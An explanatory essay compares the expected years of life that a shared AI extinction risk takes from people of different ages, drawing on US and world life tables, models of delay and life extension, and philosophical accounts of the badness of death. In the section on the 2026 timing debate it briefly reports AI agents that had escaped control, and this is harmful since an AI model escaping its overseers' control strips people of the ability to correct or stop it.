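# Unequal stakes across ages and life prospects in a shared AI extinction risk

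## What does it mean for people of different ages to share an AI extinction risk?

An AI extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI kills everyone alive. Suppose a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old in the United States both face a 10% risk. The same event would kill them both, so they are equally likely to die from it, but the 20-year-old would lose more years of life. At present death rates, the 20-year-old has about 60 years left on average, and the 80-year-old a little over nine. The 20-year-old can also wait longer for safer AI. If the companies that build AI held back for twenty years to make it safer, the 20-year-old would very probably live to see the result, and the 80-year-old very probably would not.

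Waiting matters because AI might also save lives. Some people who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) think it will bring life extension, medicine that slows or reverses ageing so that people live well beyond present limits. An 80-year-old who dies a year before that medicine arrives would not benefit from it.

Sharing an extinction risk across ages raises three questions. The first is how unequal the losses are, which we can largely calculate from death rates. The second is whether old people gain from faster AI development, which depends on disputed guesses about medicine and about how quickly AI can become safer. The third is whether an equal chance of death makes the risk fair, which we can't determine from death rates.

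The 10% is an illustration, not a forecast, but the same number appears in the debate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes supporters of an AI moratorium as asking whether even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation is tolerable.

### Years left, and the chance of dying soon

Remaining life expectancy is the average number of further years that people of a given age would live under stated death rates. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the newest official American figures, which are 59.7 years at age 20 and 9.4 years at age 80. People aged 80 have years remaining even though life expectancy at birth in the same table is 79.0 years, because the figure at birth also averages in people who die before reaching 80.

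The table is a period table, which takes the death rates of a single year, 2024, and shows how long an imaginary group of people would live if those rates never changed. The figure of 59.7 years is therefore based on the assumption that today's 20-year-old will face the same risk of dying at 70 as 70-year-olds did in 2024. Ordinary medical progress would make the true figure higher. The averages also hide differences between people of the same age, such as those between men and women. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses death rates from 2023, puts remaining life expectancy at 8.5 years for an 80-year-old man and 9.8 years for an 80-year-old woman.

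A second measure, the mortality hazard, is the rate at which people of a given age die, which is roughly their chance of dying within the next year. It is 0.07% for the 20-year-old and 4.6% for the 80-year-old, about 65 times as high. The hazard climbs steeply through old age, so the chance of living through a delay falls faster than the single-year figure suggests. In the table of Arias and colleagues, 58,997 of every 100,000 people reach 80 and 25,811 reach 90, so an 80-year-old has a 44% chance of living ten more years.

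| At 2024 US death rates | Age 20 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average further years of life | 59.7 | 9.4 |
| Chance of dying within a year | 0.07% | 4.6% |
| Chance of living 10 more years | 99% | 44% |
| Chance of living 20 more years | 97% | 4% |

Economists and philosophers put risks and losses on one scale using expected value, which is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. Expected years lost are the probability of a death multiplied by the years the person would otherwise have lived. If the catastrophe came at once, the 20-year-old's expected loss from a 10% risk would be 10% of 59.7 years, or about 6.0, and the 80-year-old's would be about 0.9. These figures are averages over two possibilities, since each person will lose either all their remaining years or none.

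### How a shared risk differs from other dangers

Unlike a shared extinction risk, most dangers are more likely to kill people of some ages than others. Disease usually threatens the old far more than the young, so the old can lose more expected years even though they have fewer left. *Can AI Do Formal Demography?* (2026), a paper on whom to vaccinate first, considers a disease that kills in a fixed proportion to ordinary mortality. The expected years that such a disease takes from a person of age *x* are proportional to μ(*x*) × *e*(*x*), where μ is the mortality hazard and *e* is remaining life expectancy. In countries with low mortality, the hazard rises proportionally faster with age than remaining life expectancy falls, so the expected loss increases with age.

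Suppose a disease raises everyone's chance of dying this year by a tenth of its current level. The 20-year-old has 60 years at stake, but the extra risk is so small that the expected loss is about a day and a half of life. The 80-year-old's expected loss is about 16 days, roughly ten times as much. Under a flat 10% risk of extinction, the 20-year-old's expected loss is more than six times the 80-year-old's, entirely because the danger doesn't rise with age.

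However, the chances are equal only among people who are alive when the event happens, so a risk that comes late would fall mostly on people who are young today. If the 10% risk came in twenty years instead of now, the 20-year-old would have about a 9.7% chance of dying in the catastrophe, because almost all 20-year-olds live to 40. The 80-year-old would have about a 0.4% chance, because they would most likely have already died of something else.

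*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how mortality risks affect people's patience, separates the risk of individual death from the risk of human extinction. People who care about their descendants can partly insure against their own deaths by having children, but this doesn't insure them against extinction, which kills the children too. An 80-year-old with grandchildren therefore has more at stake in an extinction than 9.4 years, if we count the things a person cares about, which the calculation of expected years omits.

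### Whose interests count

Bostrom's case for speed is that people now alive may live longer on average if superintelligence comes fairly soon, even at considerable risk. This case starts from a choice about whom to count. On a person-affecting view, a choice is good or bad because of its effects on people who exist now or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. On an impersonal view, the good of possible future people also counts, including people whose existence depends on the choice. The models of AI timing use a narrow version of the person-affecting view that counts only people alive today.

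The person-affecting view counts only people who are alive now. On this view, AI extinction would take away the rest of their lives, about 60 years for one of the two people and nine for the other. Delaying AI would also do serious harm if many of them died of old age in the meantime, and that harm must be weighed against the risk of extinction. The other view also counts possible people, so it adds the loss of every later generation that would otherwise have lived. That loss is so large that the gap between 60 years and nine is small by comparison, and so is the harm of waiting a few more years if waiting makes extinction less likely. The conflict between old and young over timing therefore arises mostly within the person-affecting view.

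Governments and voters give special weight to people who exist, and an 80-year-old whose only hope is a new medicine has an obvious complaint against a policy that sacrifices that hope for people who may never be born. But a conclusion that considers only the living is incomplete. In a note at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he originally planned to include an impersonal analysis but dropped it for length, and that other important factors bear on which timeline would be best overall.

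### Fair prospects and fair results

Suppose two equally sick patients need a drug, but the hospital has only one dose, so a doctor tosses a coin to decide who gets it. Before the toss each patient has a 50% chance of living, and after it one lives and the other dies. Philosophers call a judgement ex ante if it is based on people's prospects before a risk is resolved, and ex post if it is based on how things turn out for them. The patients are equal ex ante but very unequal ex post.

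Ex ante egalitarianism is the view that fairness depends on people having equal prospects before a risk is resolved. On this view, the coin toss was fair, and one patient's death, though sad, does not change that. Someone who judges ex post may still prefer a coin toss to a doctor's favouritism, but will see an inequality in the result that the toss did nothing to remove.

An extinction risk seems at first to be the ideal case for an ex ante egalitarian, who wants people to have equal prospects. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, each person's prospects are the same as under a disease that gives each person a separate 10% chance of death. But the disease would kill about one person in ten, while the AI catastrophe would kill everyone or no one. On the usual understanding of equality, the shared risk seems better than the disease because people are equal both before and after the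 event.

Two people of different ages can face the same chance of being killed in an AI catastrophe and still have unequal prospects. Suppose that, if the catastrophe happens, one will have had 20 years of life and the other 80. Their prospects are equal only if a prospect means a chance of being killed, and not if it is measured by expected years lost or by the length of a whole life. So an ex ante egalitarian has to say which kind of prospect should be equal before calling an equal chance of death fair.

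Prioritarianism is the view that "we have stronger reasons to benefit people the worse off these people ...", in the words of the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Otsuka quotes in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*. Prioritarians care about how badly off a person is in absolute terms. Unlike egalitarians, they don't think the gap between that person and others matters in itself.

A case that Parfit (1997) takes from Thomas Nagel in *Equality and Priority* illustrates the view. A parent with two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability, must choose between moving to the city and moving to a suburb. In the city, the healthy child's well-being would be 20 and the disabled child's 10. In the suburb, they would be 25 and 9. Each unit is an equal benefit, whoever receives it. The suburb has the higher total, 34 to 30. A prioritarian can still choose the city if one unit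 for the worse-off child matters more than five units for the better-off child.

To apply prioritarianism to the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old, we have to decide which of them is worse off. A prioritarian has reason to favor the 80-year-old, who has much less life ahead, but also the 20-year-old, who has had much less life so far.

### Why the timing is in dispute in 2026

These questions would be mostly academic if superintelligence were centuries away, but in 2026 the people who build AI are publicly arguing about its pace. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes a real risk that AI capabilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The statement asks the US government to support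 an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but it does not call for an immediate slowdown.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Amodei wanted developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up, and feared "catastrophic damage" from a group of AI agents as badly behaved as some that had already escaped control, but more capable. This is a weaker claim than extinction, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn of in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want a global ban on advanced AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, and instead proposes laws to limit the speed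 of development.

The September essay also gives reasons both for speed and for delay, though it doesn't mention age. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He also argues that one or two extra years of work on safety could greatly reduce the danger. The 20-year-old would lose little by waiting, since their chance of dying within two years is about 0.15%, but the 80-year-old's chance is 9.5%, nearly as high as the extinction risk in the example.

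## How many expected years does the same risk take from people of different ages?

A 10% risk of death is large compared with the ordinary risks a 20-year-old faces, but small compared with those an 80-year-old faces. At 2024 US death rates, a 20-year-old's cumulative risk of dying reaches 10% at age 59, while an 80-year-old's reaches 10% soon after the 82nd birthday. The expected years a person loses to an extinction risk also depend on when extinction would happen and how long that person would otherwise have lived.

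### The life table at six ages

Arias and colleagues calculate remaining life expectancy at a given age by dividing the total years people live beyond that age by the number who reach it. In their table, the 58,997 people who reach 80 live another 552,320 years in total, or an average of 9.4 years each. Multiplying the life expectancy at each age by 10% gives the expected years lost from a 10% chance of the catastrophe happening today.

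| Age | Average further years | Chance of dying within a year | Expected years lost to a 10% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.0 | 0.55% | 7.9 |
| 20 | 59.7 | 0.07% | 6.0 |
| 40 | 41.0 | 0.22% | 4.1 |
| 60 | 23.6 | 0.88% | 2.4 |
| 80 | 9.4 | 4.6% | 0.9 |
| 90 | 4.6 | 13.8% | 0.5 |

The loss shrinks steadily with age, and a newborn loses about 17 times as many expected years as a 90-year-old. The loss is proportional to the risk, so readers who think 10% is too high or too low can substitute their own number. Each percentage point of risk takes about seven months of expected life from a 20-year-old and about five weeks from an 80-year-old.

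Remaining life expectancy is lower worldwide than in the United States, but the gap is small among adults. Worldwide, a baby born in 2026 can expect to live 73.8 years at current death rates, according to United Nations projections in Visic's *Life Expectancy by Country, 2026*. GeoRank's *Life expectancy*, which also uses United Nations tables, gives a world average of 48.0 further years at age 30, compared with 50.3 in the United States. At age 80, the averages are about 8.3 years worldwide and 9.4 in the United States. The American table is therefore a fair guide to how losses differ by age worldwide, though not in every country.

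### The same risk ten years from now

The expected loss from a catastrophe ten years away has three parts: the probability of the catastrophe, the chance of being alive when it happens, and the years that a survivor would still have had left. In symbols, for a person of age *x* and a catastrophe of probability *p* that would come *t* years from now:

expected years lost = *p* × *S*(*x*, *t*) × *e*(*x* + *t*)

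Here *S* is the chance that someone aged *x* lives another *t* years, and *e* is remaining life expectancy at age *x* + *t*. A 20-year-old has a 99.1% chance of reaching 30, and a 30-year-old can expect to live another 50.3 years, so the expected loss is 10% × 0.991 × 50.3, or about 5.0 years. An 80-year-old has a 43.7% chance of reaching 90, and a 90-year-old can expect to live another 4.6 years, so the expected loss is 10% × 0.437 × 4.6, or about 0.2 years.

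| Age today | Chance of living 10 more years | Chance of dying in the catastrophe | Expected years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 9.9% | 6.9 |
| 20 | 99% | 9.9% | 5.0 |
| 40 | 97% | 9.7% | 3.1 |
| 60 | 88% | 8.8% | 1.4 |
| 80 | 44% | 4.4% | 0.2 |
| 90 | 8% | 0.8% | 0.02 |

In this case, the 20-year-old stands to lose about 25 times as much as the 80-year-old, compared with about six times if the catastrophe came today. If it came in twenty years, the 20-year-old's expected loss would still be 4.0 years, but the 80-year-old's would be about three days.

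Delaying the risk benefits old people as well as young people, even though the ratio grows. Putting off an unchanged 10% risk by ten years saves each person 10% of the years they would live during that decade. The 20-year-old would live through almost all of it and so saves 1.0 expected year, while the 80-year-old would live through 7.3 years of it on average and saves 0.7. The delay removes 78% of the 80-year-old's expected loss, compared with 17% of the 20-year-old's. If AI could only do harm, old people would also have good reason to want it later, so any reason for them to want it sooner has to come from the good it might do them.

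Nobody knows whether or when such a catastrophe would come, so the expected loss is an average over the possible dates. If the 10% risk were split equally between today and ten years from now, the 20-year-old would lose about 5.5 expected years and the 80-year-old about 0.6.

### What the catastrophe would replace

All the losses above are based on the assumption that, without the catastrophe, death rates would stay as they are now. Someone who expects superintelligence to extend life might instead measure the loss against a much longer life. Bostrom supposes that successful AI would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people of any age about 1,400 more years on average. A 10% risk of losing those years is an expected loss of about 140 years for both a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old.

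Lifespans could also fall between an ordinary life and 1,400 years. Bostrom considers a success that adds only 20 years to the average person's life. Very long lives might also be possible but unlikely. The table below shows the expected years lost to a 10% risk today under several such assumptions.

| Life without the catastrophe | Years lost at 20 | Years lost at 80 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 6.0 | 0.9 | 6.4 |
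| Ordinary life plus 20 years | 8.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise ordinary life | 7.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise ordinary life | 19.4 | 14.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,400 years for certain | 140 | 140 | 1.0 |

Even a 1% chance of living 1,400 years halves the ratio between the two people's losses. It adds 14 expected years to each life, which more than doubles what the 80-year-old has left today but increases what the 20-year-old has left by less than a quarter. The inequality in stakes therefore depends heavily on a guess about medicine that nobody can yet check.

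The right comparison depends on the choice people face. Suppose the choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. Without a launch, nobody gets the 1,400 years, so a launch that kills everyone takes away only the rest of their ordinary lives. The 20-year-old then has about six times as much to lose as the 80-year-old. The 1,400 years are what each might gain if the launch succeeds, so counting them as a loss too would count them twice.

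Now suppose the alternative is to wait ten years and then launch a version that is certain to succeed. A catastrophe today would then deprive many people of long lives they would otherwise have reached. A 10% risk today would take about 140 expected years from the 20-year-old, who would very probably survive the wait, and about 62 from the 80-year-old, who would have only a 44% chance of surviving it. The 80-year-old still loses less, but only because they are less likely to live to see the safer launch.

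### Illness, poverty and country

People of the same age can differ widely in how many years they have left. In the American table, a 20-year-old American Indian or Alaska Native man has 49.3 years left on average, and a 20-year-old Asian woman has 68.2. A 10% risk today would take 4.9 expected years from him and 6.8 from her. The 19-year difference in their life expectancies is about the same as that between an average 20-year-old and an average 40-year-old.

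Serious illness can matter more than age. Suppose a 40-year-old has a disease that leaves five years on average, with the same risk of death each year. A 10% extinction risk today would take half a year of expected life from this person, about as much as from an 89-year-old and much less than the 4.1 years it would take from the average 40-year-old. If the catastrophe came in ten years, the sick person would have only about a one-in-seven chance of still being alive. The expected loss would then be less than a month, compared with 3.1 years for the average 40-year-old. A young person with a fatal disease therefore has much the same stakes as a very old person, and as much reason to hope for a quick cure.

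Poverty also reduces the number of years a person would lose in a catastrophe. The World Health Organization estimated that life expectancy at birth in 2019 was 64 years in low-income countries and 81 in high-income ones, and that people aged 60 could expect to live another 17 and 24 years, respectively. The range between individual countries is wider. Visic's list for 2026 runs from 55.0 years at birth in Nigeria to 86.7 in Monaco. A 10% risk would take 5.5 expected years from a newborn in Nigeria and 8.7 from a newborn in Monaco.

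Poor countries also have much younger populations, and young people have more years left. Bostrom says this narrows the gap in average remaining years, but the average person in a rich country still has more. He cites two demographic papers for this but gives no figures.

United Nations estimates for 2023 cast doubt on the claim, at least for the poorest region. In Western Africa, a 15-year-old has 50.9 years left on average. The median age there is about 18, and an 18-year-old must have at least 47.9 years left, because remaining life expectancy can't fall by more than one year per year of age. Americans have fewer than 47.9 years left on average by age 33. The median American is about 39 and has 41.9 years left, so the median Western African has at least six more years to lose.

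A full test would weight each age by its population, since the median person's remaining years are not exactly the population's average. But a six-year difference in the opposite direction is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's claim. His claim fits Europe better, where poorer countries are not especially young. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Alternative indicators of age and population ageing* compares the share of people in each European country who have 15 or fewer years left, and finds by far the highest shares in former Soviet countries.

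A poor person usually loses fewer years in an extinction than a rich person of the same age, but people in a poor country with a very young population may still lose more years on average than people in a rich country with an old one.

Counting only years in good health would widen the relative gap between young and old. The World Health Organization estimates that a newborn can expect to live 73.3 years, 62.8 of them (86%) in good health, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). At age 60, people worldwide can expect an average of 14 more healthy years, according to GeoRank, which is about two-thirds of the roughly 21 years they have left. Years of any kind may not be the right measure of what death takes from a person.

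### Medical progress that the table leaves out

Estimates that leave out future medical progress understate a young person's remaining years far more than an old person's, because the young will live through more of it. Suppose that over the next forty years ordinary medicine adds five years to the life of anyone who reaches 60. Today's 20-year-old has a 90% chance of reaching 60, and so gains about 4.5 expected years. Their expected loss from a 10% risk today rises from 6.0 to 6.4 years. Today's 80-year-old would be 120 at the end of those forty years, and so is very unlikely to live long enough to get the full benefit.

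In France, the young have gained more years of life expectancy than the old over the past two centuries. Between 1816 and 2023, the age a 10-year-old could expect to reach rose from 57 to 84, a gain of 27 years, while for a 65-year-old it rose from 76 to 87, a gain of 11 (Our World in Data, 2025). Those 11 years doubled the time a 65-year-old had left, though, and in recent decades better survival at older ages has contributed more to the rise in life expectancy than better survival among the young. If future progress is mainly against the diseases of old age, today's young will still get most of the benefit, but not until they are old.

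Statisticians can allow for progress by building a cohort table, which follows people born in one year through the death rates they face at each age. For people who are still alive, this means forecasting death rates decades ahead. *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026) gives the British government's forecasts up to 2074. These extend ordinary trends, so they are of little use for a world in which AI either kills everyone or cures ageing.

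### Two young people who estimated their own risk

Before economists and philosophers modelled the timing of superintelligence by age, a few young people worried about AI had tried to estimate their own chances of dying from it. In 2022, a 23-year-old man in Britain, writing online under a pseudonym, compared his risk of dying from AI in the next 30 years with his risk of dying from anything else. He took the yearly chances of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what human minds can) from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He used a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives, from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, and took the other risks of death from British life tables.

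He put his chance of dying from AI by 2052 at 3.7% and from all other causes at 5.3%, so if he died within those 30 years, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the cause. That share is high mainly because so few people die between 23 and 53. An 80-year-old American's chance of dying from ordinary causes in a single year is higher than the 3.7% he estimated for AI over 30 years.

The 3.7% was probably too high for Carlsmith's own assumptions because, as one reader pointed out, Carlsmith's "existential catastrophe" includes outcomes in which people permanently lose control of their future but do not all die. Another reader objected to comparing a forecast about an unprecedented event with death rates based on actual deaths. The young man replied that the life tables were also a forecast, since they assumed that medicine, war and disease would not change over 30 years. Both numbers are uncertain,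 but the AI forecast is much more uncertain.

The following year, another pseudonymous writer, an American born in 2001, made a fuller model that included the chance of a cure for ageing. It simulated many possible lives, year by year, using American death rates and a public forecast with a median date of 2034 for AGI. The writer used judgement to set the other inputs: a rather pessimistic chance of surviving AGI, an 80% chance that survivors would eventually see ageing cured, and an average wait of five years for the cure. The writer died from AI in 35% of the simulations, died before AGI in 10%, and lived to see ageing cured in 43%. In most of the rest, the writer survived AGI but nobody cured ageing.

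These results depended heavily on the assumptions. Another run of the model used a median AGI arrival date of 2056 and an extinction risk that fell from 15% in 2023 to 1% by 2060. For people of most ages, the chance of dying from AI dropped to between 1% and 4%. Under both sets of assumptions, people born earlier were more likely to die before AGI arrived, so they were less likely to die from it or benefit from it.

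The writer did not think a 43% chance of a very long life was a reason to hurry. Faster development would save some people from dying before AGI arrives, but it would also leave less time to make AI safe. In the main estimate for someone born in 2001, avoiding death before AGI would raise the chance of a very long life by at most 10 percentage points, while making AGI safe would raise it by up to 35. Those proportions could be very different for someone born in 1946.

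## Does an old person lose less by dying than a young one?

Expected years lost are a good measure of harm only if death is worse the more life it takes from someone. Many philosophers accept some version of that idea. Others deny it, or think the amount of life lost matters less than a count of years suggests. Their reasons affect how much more a 20-year-old has to lose than an 80-year-old.

### The good life that death takes away

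On the deprivation account, death is bad for a person because of the good life they would otherwise have had. In *Against "Saving Lives"*, Chappell (2015) takes this view from the philosopher Thomas Nagel and concludes that an early death is worse for someone the more good life they would have had without it.

Ben Bradley, another philosopher, has given the account a more exact form, which Adler (2025) explains in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*. Bradley compares two lives:

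value of a death for the person who dies = value of the life they actually have − value of the life they would have had without that death

Suppose each year of life is worth one unit. For a 20-year-old who would otherwise have lived to 80, death is worth 20 − 80, or −60. For an 80-year-old who would otherwise have lived to 89, it is worth 80 − 89, or −9. The years already lived are included in both totals and cancel out, so on this account a person's past makes no difference to how much they lose.

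How much someone loses by dying also depends on how good their remaining years would be. Adler argues that extra time can make a life worse if it brings nothing but severe pain, and a death that spared someone that time would be good for them. A 20-year-old facing decades of terrible suffering could therefore lose less than a contented 80-year-old. The young lose more only if their years would be about as good as those of the old.

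The size of the loss also depends on what would have happened otherwise. In one of Bradley's cases, a bus kills a 20-year-old pedestrian, and the autopsy finds a weak blood vessel in his brain that would have burst within a week. His death is very bad for him compared with living a long life, but only slightly bad compared with living one more week. Bradley accepts both judgments because they rest on different comparisons. Likewise, how much an 80-year-old would lose in an AI catastrophe depends on whether the alternative is an ordinary old age or a cure for ageing.

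The Greek philosopher Epicurus denied that death is bad for the person who dies. He argued that death is not with us while we exist, and that when it comes, we no longer exist. Bradley answers that death can be bad without being a bad experience, because it prevents good ones. If Epicurus were right, neither the 20-year-old nor the 80-year-old would lose anything in an extinction. But an old person who died the year before a cure for ageing would also lose nothing, and so would have no complaint against delay.

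Chappell applies the deprivation account to choices between patients. In his example, a hospital has enough of a rare drug to give either Alice twenty more years or Brian and Cody five more years each. He would treat Alice, because she would gain more than the other two combined. By the same reasoning, one 20-year-old with 59.7 years left outweighs six 80-year-olds with 56.4 years left between them. Someone can agree that the 20-year-old would lose more than any one of the six and still find it disturbing to choose this way.

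### Harris's argument that everyone loses the same thing

The philosopher John Harris finds such choices invidious. In *The Value of Life*, Harris (1985) imagines a fire in a lecture theatre, with time to rescue only some of the students, and asks whether the rescuers should shout "youngest first!" He thinks they should not, even if the students range in age from 17 to 55. His "anti-ageist argument" has roughly these steps:

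1. Everyone who wants to go on living has something they value, which is the rest of their life.
2. Nobody knows how long the rest of their life will be.
3. Each person values it equally, because it is all the time they have left.
4. Ending a person's life is wrong because it thwarts their wish to go on living.
5. So people who want equally strongly to live suffer the same injustice if someone cuts their lives short, whatever their ages.

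The second step matters less than it seems to. Harris thinks the conclusion holds even for people who know they have little time left, since that time is precious to them for the same reason. He needs this stronger claim because we are only partly ignorant of when we will die. He imagines a reliable astrologer who can estimate how long each student will live, and a life table does something similar for large groups. An 80-year-old American doesn't know when they will die but can know they have a 44% chance of living ten more years.

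If the argument is sound, a 10% risk of extinction would threaten everyone with an equal loss, and the difference between the 20-year-old's expected loss of 6.0 years and the 80-year-old's 0.9 would not matter morally. Harris adds that giving less weight to short futures can wrong people twice. Suppose rescuers at an accident pass over a man because he has terminal cancer. He already had the misfortune of getting the disease, and now he loses his last months because of it.

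However, two people can suffer the same injustice without suffering the same loss. If a thief takes all of two people's savings, one may lose far more money than the other. In 1985, Harris claimed that people's remaining time is equally valuable however long it is. But in a later paper, which Holm (2024) quotes in *The Contested Value of Life*, Harris says that his own life would be "even of more value to me" if he had, among other things, more life expectancy. He denies only that other people may treat him as less entitled to care because he lacks it. On this later view, a longer future is worth more to the person who has it, and the argument is about how we should treat people who have unequal amounts to lose.

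Harris also admits that some cases are "an embarrassment" for the argument. One drug would give 120,000 cancer patients an extra month each. Another, at the same cost, would give 1,000 patients an extra ten years each. Both add 10,000 years of life in total, but most of us would choose the second, which suggests that we care how long each person gets. Harris thinks the case is also awkward for people who count years. If the first drug helped 121,000 patients, it would add slightly more life, and anyone who simply maximised years would have to choose it.

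In *Saving the Young Before the Old* (1994), Klemens Kappel and Peter Sandøe reply that the wish to go on living can't be the only thing that matters. They want to weigh it together with possible future happiness and fairness over whole lives. Future happiness usually favors the young because they have more years left. Kappel and Sandøe think fairness usually favors the young too, because a person who dies young has had a worse life than one who dies old, other things equal.

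Chappell disputes the third step. Two people who each lose "everything" can lose different amounts, because everything is not a fixed quantity. He thinks Harris confuses the equal worth of persons with how much a particular stretch of life is worth to a person. Suppose a parent has one dose of medicine and two children with the same disease, which is killing one and making the other uncomfortable. Equal concern means giving the same weight to the same interests, so the parent would not show it by tossing a coin, because the dying child has more at stake. Chappell holds that a person with sixty years to lose likewise has more at stake than a person with nine.

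Holm points to a problem with counting lives saved while ignoring how long they last. During the 1952 polio epidemic in Copenhagen, people worked in shifts to keep paralysed patients breathing by pumping air by hand. Each shift saved the patient from dying, so one child's life was saved several times a day. Counting the extra time the child lived would avoid this absurdity, but on Harris's view the length of that time doesn't matter.

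### A person with one day left

Suppose a woman will die tomorrow whatever anyone does, and she badly wants that last day. A healthy 20-year-old wants just as badly to live. A doctor can save only one of them from dying today. By Harris's argument, they would lose the same thing, so the doctor should toss a coin. That is very hard to accept when one patient would gain a day and the other about sixty years.

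Harris has two notes on very short futures, but neither removes the difficulty. In the first, he says the argument doesn't apply to people whose remaining time is so short that they don't value it. The woman does value hers, perhaps because she wants to say goodbye to her daughter, and Harris says that a little extra time can help people to "round off" their lives. In the second, he says that short gains seem worthless only to people who know how short they are. For someone who didn't know, the time would be as worthwhile as any other part of their life "of comparable duration". But this makes a day worth only as much as another day, not as much as sixty years.

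The same point holds for a choice within one life, where no question of fairness between people arises. Suppose the woman could choose between a treatment that gives her one more day and one that gives her sixty more years. She plainly has a reason to prefer the second, and she would have none if the rest of her life had the same value whatever its length. So what she would lose by dying depends in part on how long she would otherwise live.

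The test refutes the claim that the number of years lost never matters, but it doesn't prove that nine years are worth exactly nine-sixtieths as much as sixty. It is also compatible with the principle that rescuers should give everyone an equal chance, even when some have more to lose. In an AI catastrophe everyone would die, so nobody would be choosing some people over others. But a decision about when to launch superintelligence could favor some ages over others, and Harris's argument is a useful warning against dismissing old people's interests in that decision because they have few years left.

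### Weak ties to a future self

The deprivation account implies that the worst time to die is just after we begin to exist, since we then have the most life to lose. The philosopher Jeff McMahan finds it hard to believe that a 28-week-old fetus suffers a greater misfortune by dying than a teenager does.

McMahan's alternative is the time-relative interest account. As Adler reports, McMahan thinks the badness of a death depends mainly on how much good life the individual loses and how strongly they are connected, at the time of death, to the later self who would have lived it. These connections consist of memories, character, beliefs, desires and intentions. In a simple version by the bioethicist Joseph Millum, the life lost is multiplied by a fraction, which is 1 for most adolescents and adults and lower for very young children.

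A newborn American has 79.0 years left on average, and a 20-year-old has 59.7. If the newborn's fraction were below about 0.76, the newborn would lose less than the 20-year-old. If it were 0.1, the newborn's discounted loss would be 7.9 years, less than the 80-year-old's 9.4. These fractions are only illustrations, but they show that the account could rank an infant's loss below an adult's. Millum and his colleagues find it hard to justify a discount after the age of five, when a typical child has lasting memories and close friends and may fear death.

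McMahan's account makes little difference to how the 20-year-old's loss compares with the 80-year-old's. As Campbell (2019) explains in *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death*, it usually agrees with the deprivation account from young adulthood on. The main exception is dementia. In *Longevity*, Douglas MacLean (2024) describes his mother at 85, when she had Alzheimer's disease. She was mostly cheerful and took her medicines every day, but she dismissed talk of plans more than six months ahead as irrelevant. She lived nine more years. On McMahan's account, her interest at 85 in the last of those years was probably much weaker than a healthy woman's would be at the same age.

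#### What a thousand years would be worth

For someone promised a thousand years, the connections might matter a great deal even if they are strong today. A person may share few memories, beliefs or goals with the self who would be alive in 800 years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the strength of connection halves every 50 years. A year that lies *t* years ahead then counts for 2^(−*t*/50) of a year now, and *T* future years add up to:

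discounted years = (50 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/50))

| Future | Years | Discounted years |
|---|---|---|
| 80-year-old's ordinary life | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| 20-year-old's ordinary life | 59.7 | 40.6 |
| A thousand more years | 1,000 | 72.1 |

The discount reduces the value of a thousand years from about 106 times the 80-year-old's ordinary future to about eight times, and from about 17 times the 20-year-old's to less than twice. Relative to what they have now, old people would still have much more to gain from life extension than young people, but both groups would have less reason to gamble their present lives on it.

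The rate of fading in this example is a guess, and medicine that kept brains young might also preserve memories. The discount also applies only from today's point of view. A person who reached 800 would have strong connections to the next few years and as much reason as anyone to want them. Adler notes that people can feel distant from a past time and still recognise it as part of their own lives. The same could be true of times far in the future.

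#### Campbell's and Adler's objections

If we think death is worse for young adults than for newborns, we may want to save a young adult even when a newborn would gain twice as many years. Campbell argues that this leads to a contradiction in how we rank treatments. Alex and Ben are newborns with fatal diseases, and there are three possible treatments:

| Treatment | Alex dies at | Ben dies at |
|---|---|---|
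| X | birth | 80 |
| Y | 30 | 80 |
| Z | 70 | birth |

Suppose that in outcome X, Alex dies at birth and Ben lives to 80. In Y, Alex lives to 30 and Ben still lives to 80. In Z, Alex lives to 70 and Ben dies at birth. Y seems better than X, because Alex gains thirty years and Ben loses nothing. Anyone who gives priority to saving young adults must prefer Z to Y, because Z saves Alex from dying at 30, even though Ben loses eighty years and Alex gains only forty. But X seems better than Z, because it gives one child eighty good years instead of giving another seventy. These preferences are circular, and Campbell would avoid the circle by giving up the priority for young adults.

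Adler finds another odd result of using a fraction like Millum's to rank outcomes. Suppose the fraction rises steadily from 0 at birth to 1 at age five, and we measure losses against a full life of 80 years. A child who dies at one loses 79 years, which count as 15.8 (79 × 0.2). A child who dies at two loses 78 years, which count as 31.2 (78 × 0.4). By this measure, giving another good year of life to a one-year-old who would otherwise die makes the outcome worse.

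McMahan can avoid saying that we should let the child die sooner. Campbell explains that, on McMahan's view, dying at 30 can be a worse death than dying at birth, even though the person who lives to 30 is better off. McMahan can likewise say that a child who lives to two is better off than one who dies sooner, even if the later death is worse. But if a better life can end in a worse death, knowing how bad each death is doesn't tell us which outcome to choose.

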